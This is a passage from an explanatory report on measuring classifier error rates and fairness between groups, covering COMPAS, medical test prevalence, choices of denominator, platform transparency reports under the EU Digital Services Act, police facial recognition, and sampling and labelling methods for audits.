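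They then deliberately made the predictions for black defendants worse. They pooled low-risk and high-risk black defendants and assigned everyone in the pool the pool's average risk, enlarging the pool step by step. About 21% of black defendants were rearrested for a violent offence, which is below the 25% threshold, so enlarging the pool moved more people under the threshold. The FPR for black defendants fell, but it matched the white rate only when their AUC had dropped to 0.57, barely better than chance. The black defendants whom the court would still have detained were no longer the riskiest ones.

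Whether this pooling raises or lowers the FPR depends on the threshold. If the average risk had been above 25%, pooling would have moved people over the threshold and raised the FPR. But the example shows that a developer can equalise FPRs by discarding information, so equal FPRs are not evidence that the system predicts equally well for both groups.

### Which group usually has the higher rate

In practice, the group with the higher base rate usually has the higher FPR. *Algorithmic fairness with monotone likelihood ratios* (Camp, 2025) proves that this must happen at every threshold that flags some cases and not others, if two conditions hold. First, a given score must correspond to the same risk in both groups, and higher scores must correspond to higher risk. Second, the fraction of the higher-base-rate group with a given score, divided by the same fraction for the other group, must never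 fall as the score rises. This second condition is called a monotone likelihood ratio.

Groups C and E meet the second condition. The ratio of group C's share to group E's is 0.75 for greetings and 2 for both heated posts and posts with slurs. Camp found that in the COMPAS data, the ratio of black defendants' share to white defendants' share rose with the score, and that the scores came close to meeting the first condition.

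Camp also gives a minimum size for the gap. Either the ratio of the groups' FPRs is at least the ratio of their shares of benign cases, or the ratio of their FNRs is at least the ratio of their base rates. For COMPAS, either black defendants' FPR had to be at least 1.25 times that of white defendants, or white defendants' FNR had to be at least 1.31 times that of black defendants. At ProPublica's cut-off, both were true, with ratios of 1.9 and 1.7. Some popular software for fairness audits sets 0.8 to 1.25 as the acceptable range for such ratios. For these defendants, a score that met Camp's conditions would have at least one ratio at the edge of that range or outside it, regardless of how the score treated comparable people.

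The usual direction fails in several situations:

- **Label shift:** a group-blind classifier has equal FPRs whatever the base rates. Its scores then mean different things in the two groups, so Camp's first condition does not hold.
- **Blatant violations:** suppose a group's posts are 80% greetings and 20% explicit threats, all of which break the rule. Its base rate is 20%, higher than group C's, but the classifier has nothing benign to remove by mistake, so its FPR is zero.
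- **Different treatment:** if a platform sets a higher threshold for the group with the higher base rate, or gives its posts scores that are too low, that group can end up with the lower FPR.
- **Perfect prediction:** both FPRs are zero.

An auditor who finds that the group with the lower base rate has the higher FPR should therefore look more closely. The thresholds may be unequal, or one group's violations may be easy to recognise. Camp cites evidence that the likelihood-ratio condition holds for reoffending, loans, police searches and law school admissions, but does not list content moderation, where a few accounts that post crude abuse could easily break the pattern. Camp also warns against using the theorem to set an expected range for gaps or to excuse not checking a system for harm.

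### Evidence from medical tests

Medical researchers have measured how error rates vary with the base rate, which doctors call prevalence. A test's error rates can change between high-risk and low-risk populations, which is known as the spectrum effect. Usher-Smith and colleagues attribute this to many diseases being defined by a cut-off on a continuous scale. For example, a person has diabetes if their fasting blood glucose is 7.0 mmol/L or more. Every measurement has some error, which is most likely to put someone on the wrong side of the cut-off if their true value is close to it. The FPR therefore depends on the share of healthy people near the cut-off, just as a group's FPR depends on its share of borderline posts.

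They illustrated this with two simulations. In the first, they moved the whole population up or down the scale while keeping the cut-off at 7. As the disease became more common, more of the people without it were close to the cut-off, and specificity (one minus the FPR) fell. Over the range they simulated, sensitivity and specificity each varied by about 30%. In the second, the population's distribution had two separate humps, with relatively few people near the cut-off.

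The two simulated populations had different FPRs even at the same prevalence, so the base rate is not what matters most. When 20% of people had the disease, specificity was 95% in the single-hump population and 99% in the two-hump one, giving FPRs of 5% and 1%. Usher-Smith and colleagues say that sensitivity and specificity are independent of prevalence only if either everyone clearly has or clearly doesn't have the disease or the test is perfect, and if misclassification is also equally likely with and without the disease. They add that real tests rarely meet these conditions.

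Studies of real tests show a similar pattern. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses, about a third of which showed a significant association between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity. On average, specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each percentage point of added prevalence. If that held across a 30-point difference in prevalence, the FPR would be 3 to 15 points higher at the higher prevalence.

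*The association of sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence* (Murad, Lin and colleagues, 2023) analysed a much larger set of 6,909 studies from 552 meta-analyses. It ranked the studies within each meta-analysis by prevalence and compared the top quarter with the bottom quarter. The odds that a test correctly cleared a healthy person were 0.47 times as high in the top quarter as in the bottom quarter (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.51). For a test with a 10% FPR in low-prevalence studies, that would mean about 19% in high-prevalence ones. The odds of catching a true case were 1.47 times as high, so FNRs fell as FPRs rose, as they do in Camp's theorem.

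These comparisons are between studies that differed in more than prevalence. Murad and colleagues could not adjust for differences in the studies' cut-offs, and a lower cut-off would also raise both sensitivity and the FPR. Most of the reviews had no information about how severe or borderline the cases were, so the analysis could not show directly that the spectrum of patients was responsible. Murad and colleagues suggest using prevalence as a proxy for that spectrum. An auditor can similarly treat different base rates as a warning that the groups' benign posts may differ too.

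Another explanation they mention, errors in the reference standard, also applies to moderation. Suppose two groups write identical kinds of benign posts, and the classifier removes 2% of benign posts and 80% of violating ones in both. The people who label the audit sample mistake 10% of violating posts for benign ones, and the classifier catches these as often as other violating posts. Each one it catches then counts as a false positive. If 10% of a group's posts break the rule, its measured FPR is 2.9%. If 40% do, it is 6.9%. The true rate is 2% in both groups, so the entire gap comes from the labeling errors.

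## Choosing what to count errors against: posts, removals or users

After counting a group's wrongly removed posts, an auditor has to decide what to divide the count by. Dividing by the group's benign posts gives the FPR, dividing by its removals gives one minus precision, and dividing by its members gives errors per user. The auditor can also use the raw count. These measures can rank the same two groups differently, so this choice comes before any decision about samples or statistical tests.

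### Four measures on the two-group example

Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 members. As before, each group writes 1,000 borderline benign posts and 400 violating posts in a month. In each group, the classifier wrongly removes 100 borderline posts and correctly removes 300 violating ones. Group A also writes 9,000 obvious benign posts, and group B writes 49,000. The first two rows of the table show this case, and each later row changes one thing.

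| | Wrong removals | Correct removals | Per benign post (FPR) | Per removal (one minus precision) | Per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 100 | 300 | 1.0% | 25% | 0.1 |
| Group B | 100 | 300 | 0.2% | 25% | 0.1 |
| Group B with harsher treatment | 300 | 300 | 0.6% | 50% | 0.3 |
| Group B posting five times as much as A, in A's mix | 500 | 1,500 | 1.0% | 25% | 0.5 |
| Group A with three times the violations | 100 | 900 | 1.0% | 10% | 0.1 |

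The first two rows differ only in the FPR, because it is the only measure whose denominator includes group B's extra greetings. In the third row, where the classifier is three times as strict with group B's borderline posts, only the FPR makes group A look worse off. (The 50% assumes that the harsher treatment catches no extra violations. If it caught all 400, 43% of group B's removals would be wrong, still well above group A's 25%.)

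In the fourth row, group B writes five times as many posts of every kind as group A, including violating ones. The classifier treats each kind of post the same way for both groups, so the FPR and precision match. But the average member of group B wrongly loses a post every two months, compared with every ten months in group A. That fivefold gap would concern an auditor who cares about how errors affect people, but one who cares about how the system handles posts would find nothing wrong.

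### How each denominator can mislead

| Measure | Question it answers | What can change it while treatment stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| FPR | How likely is a benign post to come down? | The share of obvious benign posts |
| One minus precision | How likely is a removal to be a mistake? | The number of violations the classifier catches |
| Errors per user | How many benign posts does an average member lose? | How much members post, and how many never post |
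| Plain count | How many benign posts came down? | The size of the group and how much it posts |

Replacing the FPR with precision would stop greetings from affecting the measure, but easily caught violations would distort it in a similar way. In the last row of the first table, group A's benign posts are as likely to be removed as before, yet the share of its removals that are wrong falls from 25% to 10%. This happens because the group now writes more violating posts and the classifier catches 900 of them instead of 300.

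They can also hide harsher treatment. If group B faced the harsher classifier and lost 300 benign posts, but the classifier also caught 2,700 crude threats from a few of its members, only 10% of group B's removals would be wrong, and it would seem better treated than group A. Conversely, a group that rarely breaks the rule gets poor precision however the classifier treats it. In the earlier label-shift example, groups C and D had identical FPRs, but 20% of group C's removals were wrong, compared with 33% of group D's, because group D had fewer violations.

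This matters for the COMPAS dispute, where the developer's defence relied partly on precision. Black defendants had the higher base rate, which raises precision. If COMPAS had given them the same FPR and FNR as white defendants, its precision would have been about 70% for black defendants, compared with 59% for white defendants. Its actual precision for black defendants was 63%, so precision was similar for the two groups even though their error rates were very different.

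Errors per user depend on who counts as a user. Suppose group B also has 9,000 members who read but never post. Including them lowers group B's errors per user from 0.1 to 0.01, although the number of errors is the same. Counting only members who posted during the month avoids this. An average also doesn't show how the errors are spread. Group A's 100 errors could fall on 100 people once each or on five people 20 times each, and those five might well give up posting. If all 1,000 members of group A posted, the share of active members who lost at least one benign post would be 10% in the first case and 0.5% in the second.

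The plain count of errors is the least useful measure for comparing groups of different sizes, since a group with ten times as many members will usually have about ten times as many errors. It is more useful for judging the scale of the harm, or how many reviewers a platform needs to correct the errors.

### When a class or a group is very small

A rate is also unreliable when its denominator is small. Brzezinski, Stachowiak and colleagues (2024), in *Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance*, examined how this affects six common fairness measures. Each is the difference between two groups in one of the following:

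- accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct
- the share of items flagged, which demographic parity compares
- the true positive rate (one minus the FNR)
- the FPR
- precision
- the share of unflagged items that are truly negative

Most of the study uses no real data. Brzezinski and colleagues listed every way to distribute 56 items among eight cells, which hold the true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives for each of two groups. This gave 553,270,671 combinations, which they treated as equally likely. They then looked at which values each measure took when positives made up 1/28, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 or 27/28 of the items, and when one group made up each of those shares.

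Changes in the share of positives affected all six measures. Changes in the groups' relative size affected all but the differences in the FPR and the true positive rate, and even these became undefined when a group had no items in the denominator. Differences in accuracy and in the share flagged changed somewhat with both proportions, but they always kept a wide range of possible values, and the chance of a perfectly equal result stayed almost constant. The two measures based on predictions, differences in precision and in negative predictive value, did worst. Their values were no longer centred on equality when the groups differed in size.

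The finding that the FPR gap is sensitive to the share of positives is consistent with the textbook view that the FPR does not depend on the base rate, because the share of positives changes how coarse the FPR is. Suppose only two of 56 items are benign, one in each group. Each group's FPR can then only be 0% or 100%, and the two rates are equal in half of the possible results. With 28 benign items, an exact match is much less likely. An auditor therefore learns very little from finding equal FPRs in a tiny sample of benign posts.

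To check these patterns on real classifiers, Brzezinski and colleagues trained six kinds of model to predict which people in an American census dataset earned more than $50,000, and compared the results for women and men. They drew samples of 1,100 people and varied the share of high earners, and separately the share of women, from 1% to 99%, repeating each test 50 times. The FPR gap became unstable when there were few low earners. The gap in true positive rates became unstable when there were few high earners, and gaps in precision were even less stable than the other two.

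This slightly favors the FPR for moderation. Benign posts are plentiful on most platforms, so a gap in FPR is calculated from far more posts than a gap in FNR. But stability alone is not enough reason to choose a measure. Differences in accuracy were among the steadiest in the study, yet accuracy is close to useless when almost every post is benign, as platforms' reports to the EU show.

The study also leaves out the problem that greetings cause. In the census experiment, both groups always had the same base rate. A table of eight counts does not distinguish between kinds of benign item, so the exhaustive list could not show what happens when one group's benign posts are easier than the other's. Brzezinski and colleagues call it a strong assumption that all combinations are equally likely, and note that using only 56 items may exaggerate how often ties and undefined values occur.

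### Meta's precision and false positive volume

Meta has published figures with several of these denominators. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) states that users produced hundreds of billions of pieces of content on Facebook and Instagram that quarter, and that Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1% of them. The same report gives precision as more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, so about one removal in ten was a mistake. Both figures describe the same errors, but the first divides them by all content and the second by removals. The first is practically an FPR, even though an FPR divides by benign content only, because violating posts are such a small part of the total.

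Meta bases its precision figure on a sample of removed posts. According to its *Precision* (2025), reviewers label each post as violating or not, and Meta reports the share that broke its rules, with a 95% range. Sometimes two people review the same post, and a third settles any disagreement. The measure covers most of Meta's enforcement.

Meta also estimates the plain count. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) explains that the company does not simply multiply all removals by the overall error share, since precision varies between policies. It makes a separate estimate for each policy *h* and adds them up:

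False positive volume = Σ<sub>h</sub> removals<sub>h</sub> × (1 − precision<sub>h</sub>)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that Meta removes 300 million posts for spam with 95% precision and 8 million for violence and incitement with 70% precision. It has then wrongly removed 15 million posts for spam and 2.4 million for violence and incitement. Overall precision is 94%, and an analyst who applied that figure to the violence policy would estimate fewer than 500,000 wrong removals there, about a fifth of the true number. Overall precision is an average weighted by the number of removals under each policy, so it would rise in a quarter with a lot more easily recognised spam, even if Meta handled political anger exactly as before.

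Even a small error percentage can mean a very large number of mistakes. Nightingale reported in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes* that there were more than 36.5 million false positives on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025. If the platforms carried at least 200 billion pieces of content, these 52.7 million mistakes were at most about 0.03% of the total.

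The count can also reveal problems that a rate averages out. Meta disclosed in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that a bug had more than doubled the number of false positives for a very brief period in the fourth quarter of 2025, while its rate of mistakes was otherwise consistent. A quarterly average would poorly reflect the experience of the people affected in that period.

By the end of the first half of 2026, precision averaged around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). These global averages don't measure fairness between groups. An average of 91% could mean 91% precision for everyone, or 95% for most authors and 60% for a group that accounts for about a ninth of removals.

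### What platforms report under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law that has applied in full since February 2024, requires platforms to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. The law doesn't define accuracy, but in the usual technical sense it counts every post a system rightly leaves up as a success. Harmless posts such as greetings therefore inflate accuracy even more directly than they lower the false positive rate.

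In *Operationalizing Content Moderation “Accuracy” in the Digital Services Act* (2024), Wei, Zufall and Jia demonstrated the problem with a deliberately crude filter that removed any comment containing one of ten words associated with toxicity. They ran it on 1.7 million comments from news sites, 5.9% of which were toxic. It removed about 57,000 comments, of which roughly 33,000 were toxic. Its accuracy was nearly 95%, but a filter that removed nothing would have scored 94%. The word filter caught only 33% of the toxic comments (its recall, or true positive rate), and its precision was 58%. These counts imply an FPR of about 1.5%, even though 42% of the filter's removals were wrong.

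Wei and colleagues argue that "accuracy" in the law should therefore mean precision and recall. They add a legal argument that each false positive interferes with someone's freedom of expression and each false negative is a failure to act against discriminatory content, so a regulator needs a measure of each kind of error to see how a platform balances the two rights. They also cite the acknowledgement, in expert guidelines that influenced the EU's AI Act, that accuracy may not be the most appropriate metric for every application.

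Recall suits its half of this argument better than precision does. If a platform's users began to post more blatant abuse, precision would rise, but a lawful post would be just as likely to be removed. Precision reflects how much a regulator can trust the platform's removals. The chance that a lawful post is removed seems closer to what freedom of expression protects, and the regulator needs the FPR to measure it, even though the FPR depends on how many greetings and other harmless posts are counted.

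The EU has since introduced a common reporting template that asks for precision and recall as well as accuracy. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined the first such reports from the EU's eight largest social media platforms, covering the second half of 2025. Most platforms reported near-perfect performance. Facebook's accuracy rounded to 100%, although its recall was only 52%.

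The template doesn't ask for the FPR, but the other three figures determine it if they all describe the same set of posts. The share *p* of those posts that break the rules is:

*p* = (1 − accuracy) / [(1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision)/precision]

Chouldechova's identity then gives the FPR. The last two columns below are calculated this way from the platforms' own figures, so they are only approximate.

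| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share violating | Implied FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube, excluding ads | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | 1.1% | 0.0003% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 75% | 0.6% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | 74% | 11% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 96% | 62% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | over 100% | impossible |

The platforms probably measured different things, since TikTok's FPR would otherwise be more than 200,000 times YouTube's. YouTube's figures fit a sample of ordinary uploads, most of them harmless. It is hard to believe that 74% to 96% of everything on X, Pinterest or TikTok breaks the rules, so these companies may have tested their systems mainly on posts that someone had already flagged, or taken the three figures from different samples. Snapchat's figures cannot all describe one set of posts, because a classifier with 94% precision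 and 95% recall must have an accuracy of about 89% or more.

YouTube's system had a very low implied FPR, equivalent to wrongly removing about three in every million benign posts, but it caught only 15 in every 10,000 violating posts, and 14% of the posts it removed were benign.

Two precision figures for the same platform can differ because they cover different removals. Facebook's EU report gave 96% for automated moderation. Meta's global figure for roughly the same period was just over 90%, but it also includes decisions by human reviewers.

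These reports come closest to comparing groups when they break figures down by language, which the DSA requires for all 24 official EU languages. Trujillo and colleagues found that only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24. X covered seven, while TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube broke their figures down by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. A breakdown by country would hide poor treatment of posts in a minority language, because posts in the majority language would dominate the average.

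Outsiders who want to calculate errors per user face a different problem, because the user counts that platforms report can be unreliable. The DSA requires large platforms to report their monthly active users in each country, but YouTube reported 47 million for the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. Google, which owns YouTube, said that limits on tracking people across devices could cause overcounting. Dividing errors by the reported number would give less than half the true rate, even if every resident used YouTube.

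### Appeals as a denominator

Many outsiders have used appeals to estimate how often platforms make mistakes. The European Commission says that since the DSA took effect, users have appealed 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' internal complaint systems, and platforms have reversed 30% of them. That figure is a share of appealed decisions, not of all removals, and users choose whether to appeal.

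Meta's data show that its actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled in one quarter in late 2024, to 66.6 million. The number of appeals stayed level, but the number of successful ones more than doubled. In *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, Davy concluded from these figures that at least some of the extra removals were probably unjustified, but cautioned against using appeals to estimate precision, because some people and groups are much more likely to appeal than others.

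The two-group example shows how much this can distort a comparison. Both groups have 100 wrong removals and 300 correct ones. Suppose that group A's members appeal half of the wrong removals and a tenth of the correct ones, and that the platform decides every appeal correctly. They win 50 of 80 appeals, or 63%. If group B's members appeal half of all removals, they win 50 of 200, or 25%. Group A would seem to suffer far more mistakes, although its members are only more selective about which removals they appeal. A group whose members never appeal because they distrust the platform would seem to suffer no mistakes at all.

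### Police facial recognition

Live facial recognition cameras compare the faces of people who walk past with a police watchlist and alert officers to possible matches. To calculate a false alert rate, police forces usually divide the number of alerts that identify the wrong person by the number of faces scanned. Most passers-by look nothing like anyone on the watchlist, so including them lowers this rate, much as including birthday greetings lowers a moderation system's FPR.

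London's Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces in the year to September 2025. According to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*, the force reported ten false alerts, or 0.0003% of faces scanned. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) credited the cameras with 962 arrests over the same period. If each arrest followed a correct alert, false alerts were at most about 1% of all alerts. That is still a good result, but it is about 3,000 times the rate per face.

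A trial at London railway stations shows how much the error rate per face scanned can differ from the share of alerts that are wrong. *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), by the British civil liberties group Big Brother Watch, reports that the British Transport Police had scanned more than 330,000 faces by June, with one false alert and no correct ones. The rate per face was 0.0003%, the same as the Met's, but every alert was wrong. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that by the end of the trial the police had scanned more than 500,000 faces and spent £320,000, still with one false match and no arrests directly from the technology. The rate per face had fallen to 0.0002% only because the police had scanned more faces.

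Eight of the Met's ten false alerts concerned black people. The force said the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. False alerts are certainly few, and the Metropolitan Police's later statement *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* reports only 12 in a year when more than three million faces were scanned. But whether eight out of ten is surprising depends on what share of the people scanned were black. If a fifth of them were, and everyone had the same risk of a false alert, a result this lopsided would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 times. By the usual statistical standard, it would be consistent with chance only if black people made up about 44% or more of those scanned. Judging the imbalance therefore requires the number of people scanned in each ethnic group, which neither an overall false alert rate nor a count of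 false alerts by ethnicity provides.

Even a proven gap would not show that the software is worse at recognising black faces. If many people on the watchlist are black, a black passer-by is more likely to resemble someone on it, just as a group with more borderline posts is more likely to have one removed.

Critics also dispute the numerator, or which alerts count as errors. Big Brother Watch's *The Met Police’s use of live facial recognition branded “chilling” by campaigners* quotes a complaint that most of the people the system flagged were not wanted for arrest. The Met can count such an alert as correct if the camera identified the right person. Someone whom officers stop with no intention of arresting them might call it an error, and changing the denominator will not resolve that disagreement.

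### Safety classifiers for language models

AI developers use classifiers to block requests for dangerous help from a language model, such as instructions for making a biological weapon. A developer can report wrongly blocked conversations as a share of all conversations, but most are about recipes, homework or computer code and are at no risk of being blocked.

In an invented example, a model handles a million harmless conversations a day, 1,000 of them from biologists. The classifier wrongly blocks 500 conversations, including 300 of the biologists'. Its overall FPR is 0.05%, which few customers would notice, but the rate is 30% for biologists and 0.02% for everyone else. If the number of other users doubled, the overall rate would fall to about 0.035%, but the classifier would still block 300 of the biologists' conversations. Security researchers could face the same problem with a classifier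 that blocks help with hacking.

The same classifier would look terrible if judged by one minus precision, the share of its blocks that are mistakes. If it also caught 20 dangerous requests a day, that share would be 96%. A developer might reasonably accept this to prevent a catastrophe, since blocking a recipe does very little harm. The harm to biologists is harder to dismiss, and the developer can measure it only by calculating a separate false positive rate for harmless conversations about biology.

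## Sampling and labelling the posts that were left up

In the two-group example, group B writes 50,000 benign posts in a month, and the classifier leaves 49,900 of them up. On a real platform, hardly anyone reviews posts like these. Reviewers check samples of removed posts, and users appeal removals, but an auditor can estimate only precision from the samples, and appeals give a biased estimate of it. To calculate an FPR, the auditor also needs to know how many benign posts stayed up.

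Outsiders often have the opposite problem, because they can see only the posts that stayed up, and none of those is a false positive. Wei and colleagues had this problem when they estimated what share of personal attacks the moderators of six Reddit forums removed. Their records of removed comments were incomplete, so they assumed that every removal was correct. This assumption gives an upper limit for recall, but it also sets the FPR to zero.

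One solution is to collect posts before moderators can remove them and then run the classifier on them. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used tweets that other researchers had collected ten minutes after posting, when Twitter had probably removed very few. This works only if outsiders can run the classifier themselves, as they can with commercial moderation services.

### A random sample finds few errors

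Suppose an auditor draws 5,000 of group B's benign posts at random and checks how many the classifier removed. If the true false positive rate (FPR) is 0.2%, the sample will contain about 10 errors. If it contains exactly 10, the 95% interval for the FPR runs from roughly 0.1% to 0.37%.

Only 2% of group B's benign posts are borderline, and the classifier makes all its mistakes on those. The interval is therefore consistent with the classifier removing anywhere from 5% to 18% of group B's borderline posts. It removes 10% of group A's, so the auditor couldn't tell whether it is half as strict with group B or nearly twice as strict.

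To estimate a rate *p* to within 20% of its value, with 95% confidence, an auditor needs about this many randomly chosen benign posts:

*n* = (1.96/0.2)² × (1 − *p*)/*p*

The auditor would need to label about 9,500 posts for group A, at 1.0%, and 48,000 for group B, at 0.2%. The formula assumes that the group has written far more posts than the auditor samples. Group B needs five times as many labels because it sends more greetings, and reviewers would apply nearly all of those labels to greetings.

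### Stratified sampling by classifier score

Every false positive is a removed post, so an auditor with access to the removals knows where to look. Stratified sampling makes use of this:

1. Sort the group's posts into bands by classifier score, with one boundary at the decision threshold.
2. Have reviewers label a random sample from each band.
3. Multiply the benign share of each sample by the number of posts in the band, which gives an estimate of the band's benign posts.
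4. Divide the estimate for the bands at or above the threshold by the estimate for all bands.

If band *h* contains *N*<sub>h</sub> posts, and reviewers label *n*<sub>h</sub> of them and find *b*<sub>h</sub> benign, then:

FPR = Σ<sub>h at or above threshold</sub> *N*<sub>h</sub> × *b*<sub>h</sub>/*n*<sub>h</sub> ÷ Σ<sub>all h</sub> *N*<sub>h</sub> × *b*<sub>h</sub>/*n*<sub>h</sub>

Each label has a weight of *N*<sub>h</sub>/*n*<sub>h</sub>, the number of posts it stands for. Here is how this might look for group B, including its 400 violating posts, if the threshold is 0.5:

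| Score | Posts | Labelled | Found benign | Weight | Estimated benign posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more (removed) | 400 | 200 | 50 | 2 | 100 |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 2,000 | 200 | 191 | 10 | 1,910 |
| Below 0.1 | 48,000 | 200 | 200 | 240 | 48,000 |

The estimated FPR is 100 of 50,010, or 0.2%, and the 95% interval for that month's posts is about 0.17% to 0.23%. The random sample of 5,000 posts required more than eight times as many labels and gave an interval about four times as wide. Labelling all 400 removals would eliminate the sampling error in the numerator.

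Leaving out the weights would make the false positive rate (FPR) badly wrong. Reviewers found 441 benign posts, 50 of which had been removed, so the unweighted FPR would be 11%.

The same 600 labels give a much less precise estimate of the false negative rate (FNR). Reviewers found no violations among 200 posts from the lowest band, but the violation rate in that band could still be as high as about 1.5%, or 720 posts. That many violations would hardly change the FPR, since 720 posts is a small part of its denominator, but the FNR could be anywhere from 23% to 73%.

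Wei and colleagues concentrated on this harder problem because recall (one minus the FNR) depends on violations hidden among the posts left up. Their simulation used the 1.7 million news comments and the ten-word filter described earlier. They wanted to estimate, to within 20%, the share of toxic comments among those the filter had left up. That share was 4.1%. They call it the "false negative rate", but the filter's FNR in the usual sense was 67%. They trained a separate language model to score the comments, sorted the comments into bands by score and compared ways of dividing the labels between the bands.

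The best designs needed up to half as many labels as random sampling, while the worst saved nothing. Wei and colleagues recommend bands with equal numbers of comments and a small pilot sample from each to show where further labels will help most. A few labels are enough for a band if almost all or almost none of its comments are toxic, but a mixed band needs more. Using too many bands wastes labels on pilots. In the Reddit study, the estimated savings ranged from 15% to 42%, even though the scoring model was trained on data from a different forum.

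A poor scoring model makes stratified sampling less efficient but doesn't bias the result, because people still decide which posts break the rule. This is also true for the FPR, and the weights and pilots carry over too, but the size of the saving doesn't. An auditor of false positives already knows which posts the classifier removed, and no scoring model can separate missed violations from other posts as cleanly as that.

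An auditor also has to sample each group separately. When Meta has too few samples to estimate precision for some part of its enforcement, it uses the figure for the next broader level. That is sensible for a company-wide total, but doing the same for a small group would replace the group's error rate with an average and could hide the difference the audit was meant to find.

### Repeated posts by one author

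The intervals so far treat each post as a separate piece of evidence, but ten errors could come from ten people or from one person who posted the same joke ten times. Hartmann and colleagues mention an extreme case, a well-known hate speech dataset in which a single author wrote 90% of the racist tweets.

If a sample contains *m* posts from each author, and *ρ* is the correlation between errors on posts by the same author, then *n* posts give about as much information as *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. Suppose group B's 5,000 sampled posts come from 500 authors with ten posts each, and *ρ* is 0.3. The sample is then equivalent to about 1,350 independent posts, and the interval is nearly twice as wide as it would be if all 5,000 were independent.

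An auditor can allow for this by resampling authors instead of posts. The auditor draws authors at random, with replacement, keeps all of each author's posts and recalculates the FPR. After a few thousand repetitions, the spread of the results gives the interval. It also helps to drop reposts, as Tonneau and colleagues did with retweets. Labelling every removal does not solve the problem if the auditor wants to know how the classifier will treat the group next month, since the person with the joke may no longer be posting it.

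### When the labels are wrong

Labelling errors can also raise a measured FPR. In the earlier example with different base rates, if reviewers mark 10% of group A's 400 violating posts as benign, 30 of its 300 correct removals are counted as false positives, and its measured FPR rises from 1.0% to about 1.3% (130 of 10,040).

Labelling errors on posts that were left up affect the FPR much less than errors on removed posts. If reviewers wrongly marked 1% of group B's 49,900 benign posts that were left up as violations, the group's FPR would still be about 0.2%. An auditor with a limited budget should therefore spend it on labelling removed posts carefully. The auditor should also hide the classifier's decision from reviewers, because they might defer to it.

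Reviewers who misread one group's posts as the classifier does can completely hide unfair treatment. Suppose the classifier wrongly removes 300 of group B's borderline posts, three times as many as before, because it mistakes the group's dialect for abuse. If reviewers also misjudge 200 of them, only 100 will count as errors. The measured FPR will be 0.2%, the same as under equal treatment.

Some evidence suggests that this could happen. In *A Keyword Based Approach to Understanding the Overpenalization of Marginalized Groups*, Yee, Schoenauer Sebag and colleagues (2022) audited a Twitter model that limited the spread of mildly abusive tweets. They cite research suggesting that annotators' bias against African-American English contributes to bias in the models trained on their labels, and a finding that annotators agree less about moderately hateful posts than about severely hateful ones.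 Twitter had five people label each tweet and used the majority label, which removes occasional slips but not a bias that most of the five share.

High agreement between annotators can be misleading for the same reason that a low FPR can. In the HateDay study, all three annotators agreed on 93.4% of tweets, but only 0.7% of tweets were hateful on average and most of the rest were easy to judge. Agreement measured only on removed posts would be more informative.

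Labels can also change over time or differ between teams. Meta reported that the measured prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025, and attributed the increase to changes in reviewer training and workflow. If the teams labelling two language groups differed that much, an audit could find a gap between the groups that came entirely from the labels.

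Meta has also said that it will use AI tools to help measure prevalence. Automated labels would make large samples much cheaper, but different models often misclassify the same posts, as the four models tested on HateCheck did. An audit that uses one model to check another would miss the mistakes they share.

Many audits assume that the labels are right. In *Putting Fairness Principles into Practice*, Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2019) studied a classifier in use at Google and treated its raters as unbiased, though they acknowledged that this was hard to check. Bakalar and colleagues note that researchers often admit labels may be biased but rarely measure the bias. The most direct way to check is to have specialists, including people who speak the dialect, relabel a random sample of removals from each group. If the specialists overturn many more labels for one group, the auditor should correct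 that group's FPR before comparing it with others.

### Assigning posts to groups

Bakalar and colleagues point out that an audit can compare the people who produce content, the people who see it or the people it targets. An auditor can also group posts by subject. An audit that does this by searching for the word "muslim" will miss a Muslim woman's birthday greeting, because the greeting is not about Muslims. Such searches leave out many obviously benign posts, so they will often give higher FPRs than grouping by author.

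It is hard to sort posts by author group because platforms seldom know their users' race or religion. In Beutel and colleagues' study, few users had shared their demographic details, and those who did may not post like everyone else. Yee and colleagues avoided demographic data by training a simple model to predict from a tweet's words whether it was a false positive. They then examined the 350 words that most strongly predicted one, which included identity terms such as "gay" and "muslim", reclaimed slurs, and the names of countries and politicians. This method can reveal problems an auditor wouldn't have thought to look for, but it doesn't give the FPR for any group of authors.

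Guessing authors' groups introduces its own errors. Suppose a tool assigns 10% of each group's posts to the other group at random. The posts labelled "group A" now include 9,000 benign posts from group A and 5,000 from group B, with 100 false positives in total, so the measured FPR is 0.7%. The rate for posts labelled "group B" is still about 0.2%, so the measured gap shrinks from fivefold to just over threefold.

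Errors in identifying group members can make a gap look larger if they are not random. A tool that identifies members by their slang will find those whose posts a classifier is most likely to misclassify, and miss members who write like everyone else. Even language and location can be uncertain. Tonneau and colleagues inferred Twitter users' countries from what the users had written in their profiles, and warn that some tweets probably ended up in the wrong sample.

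### Research datasets and ordinary traffic

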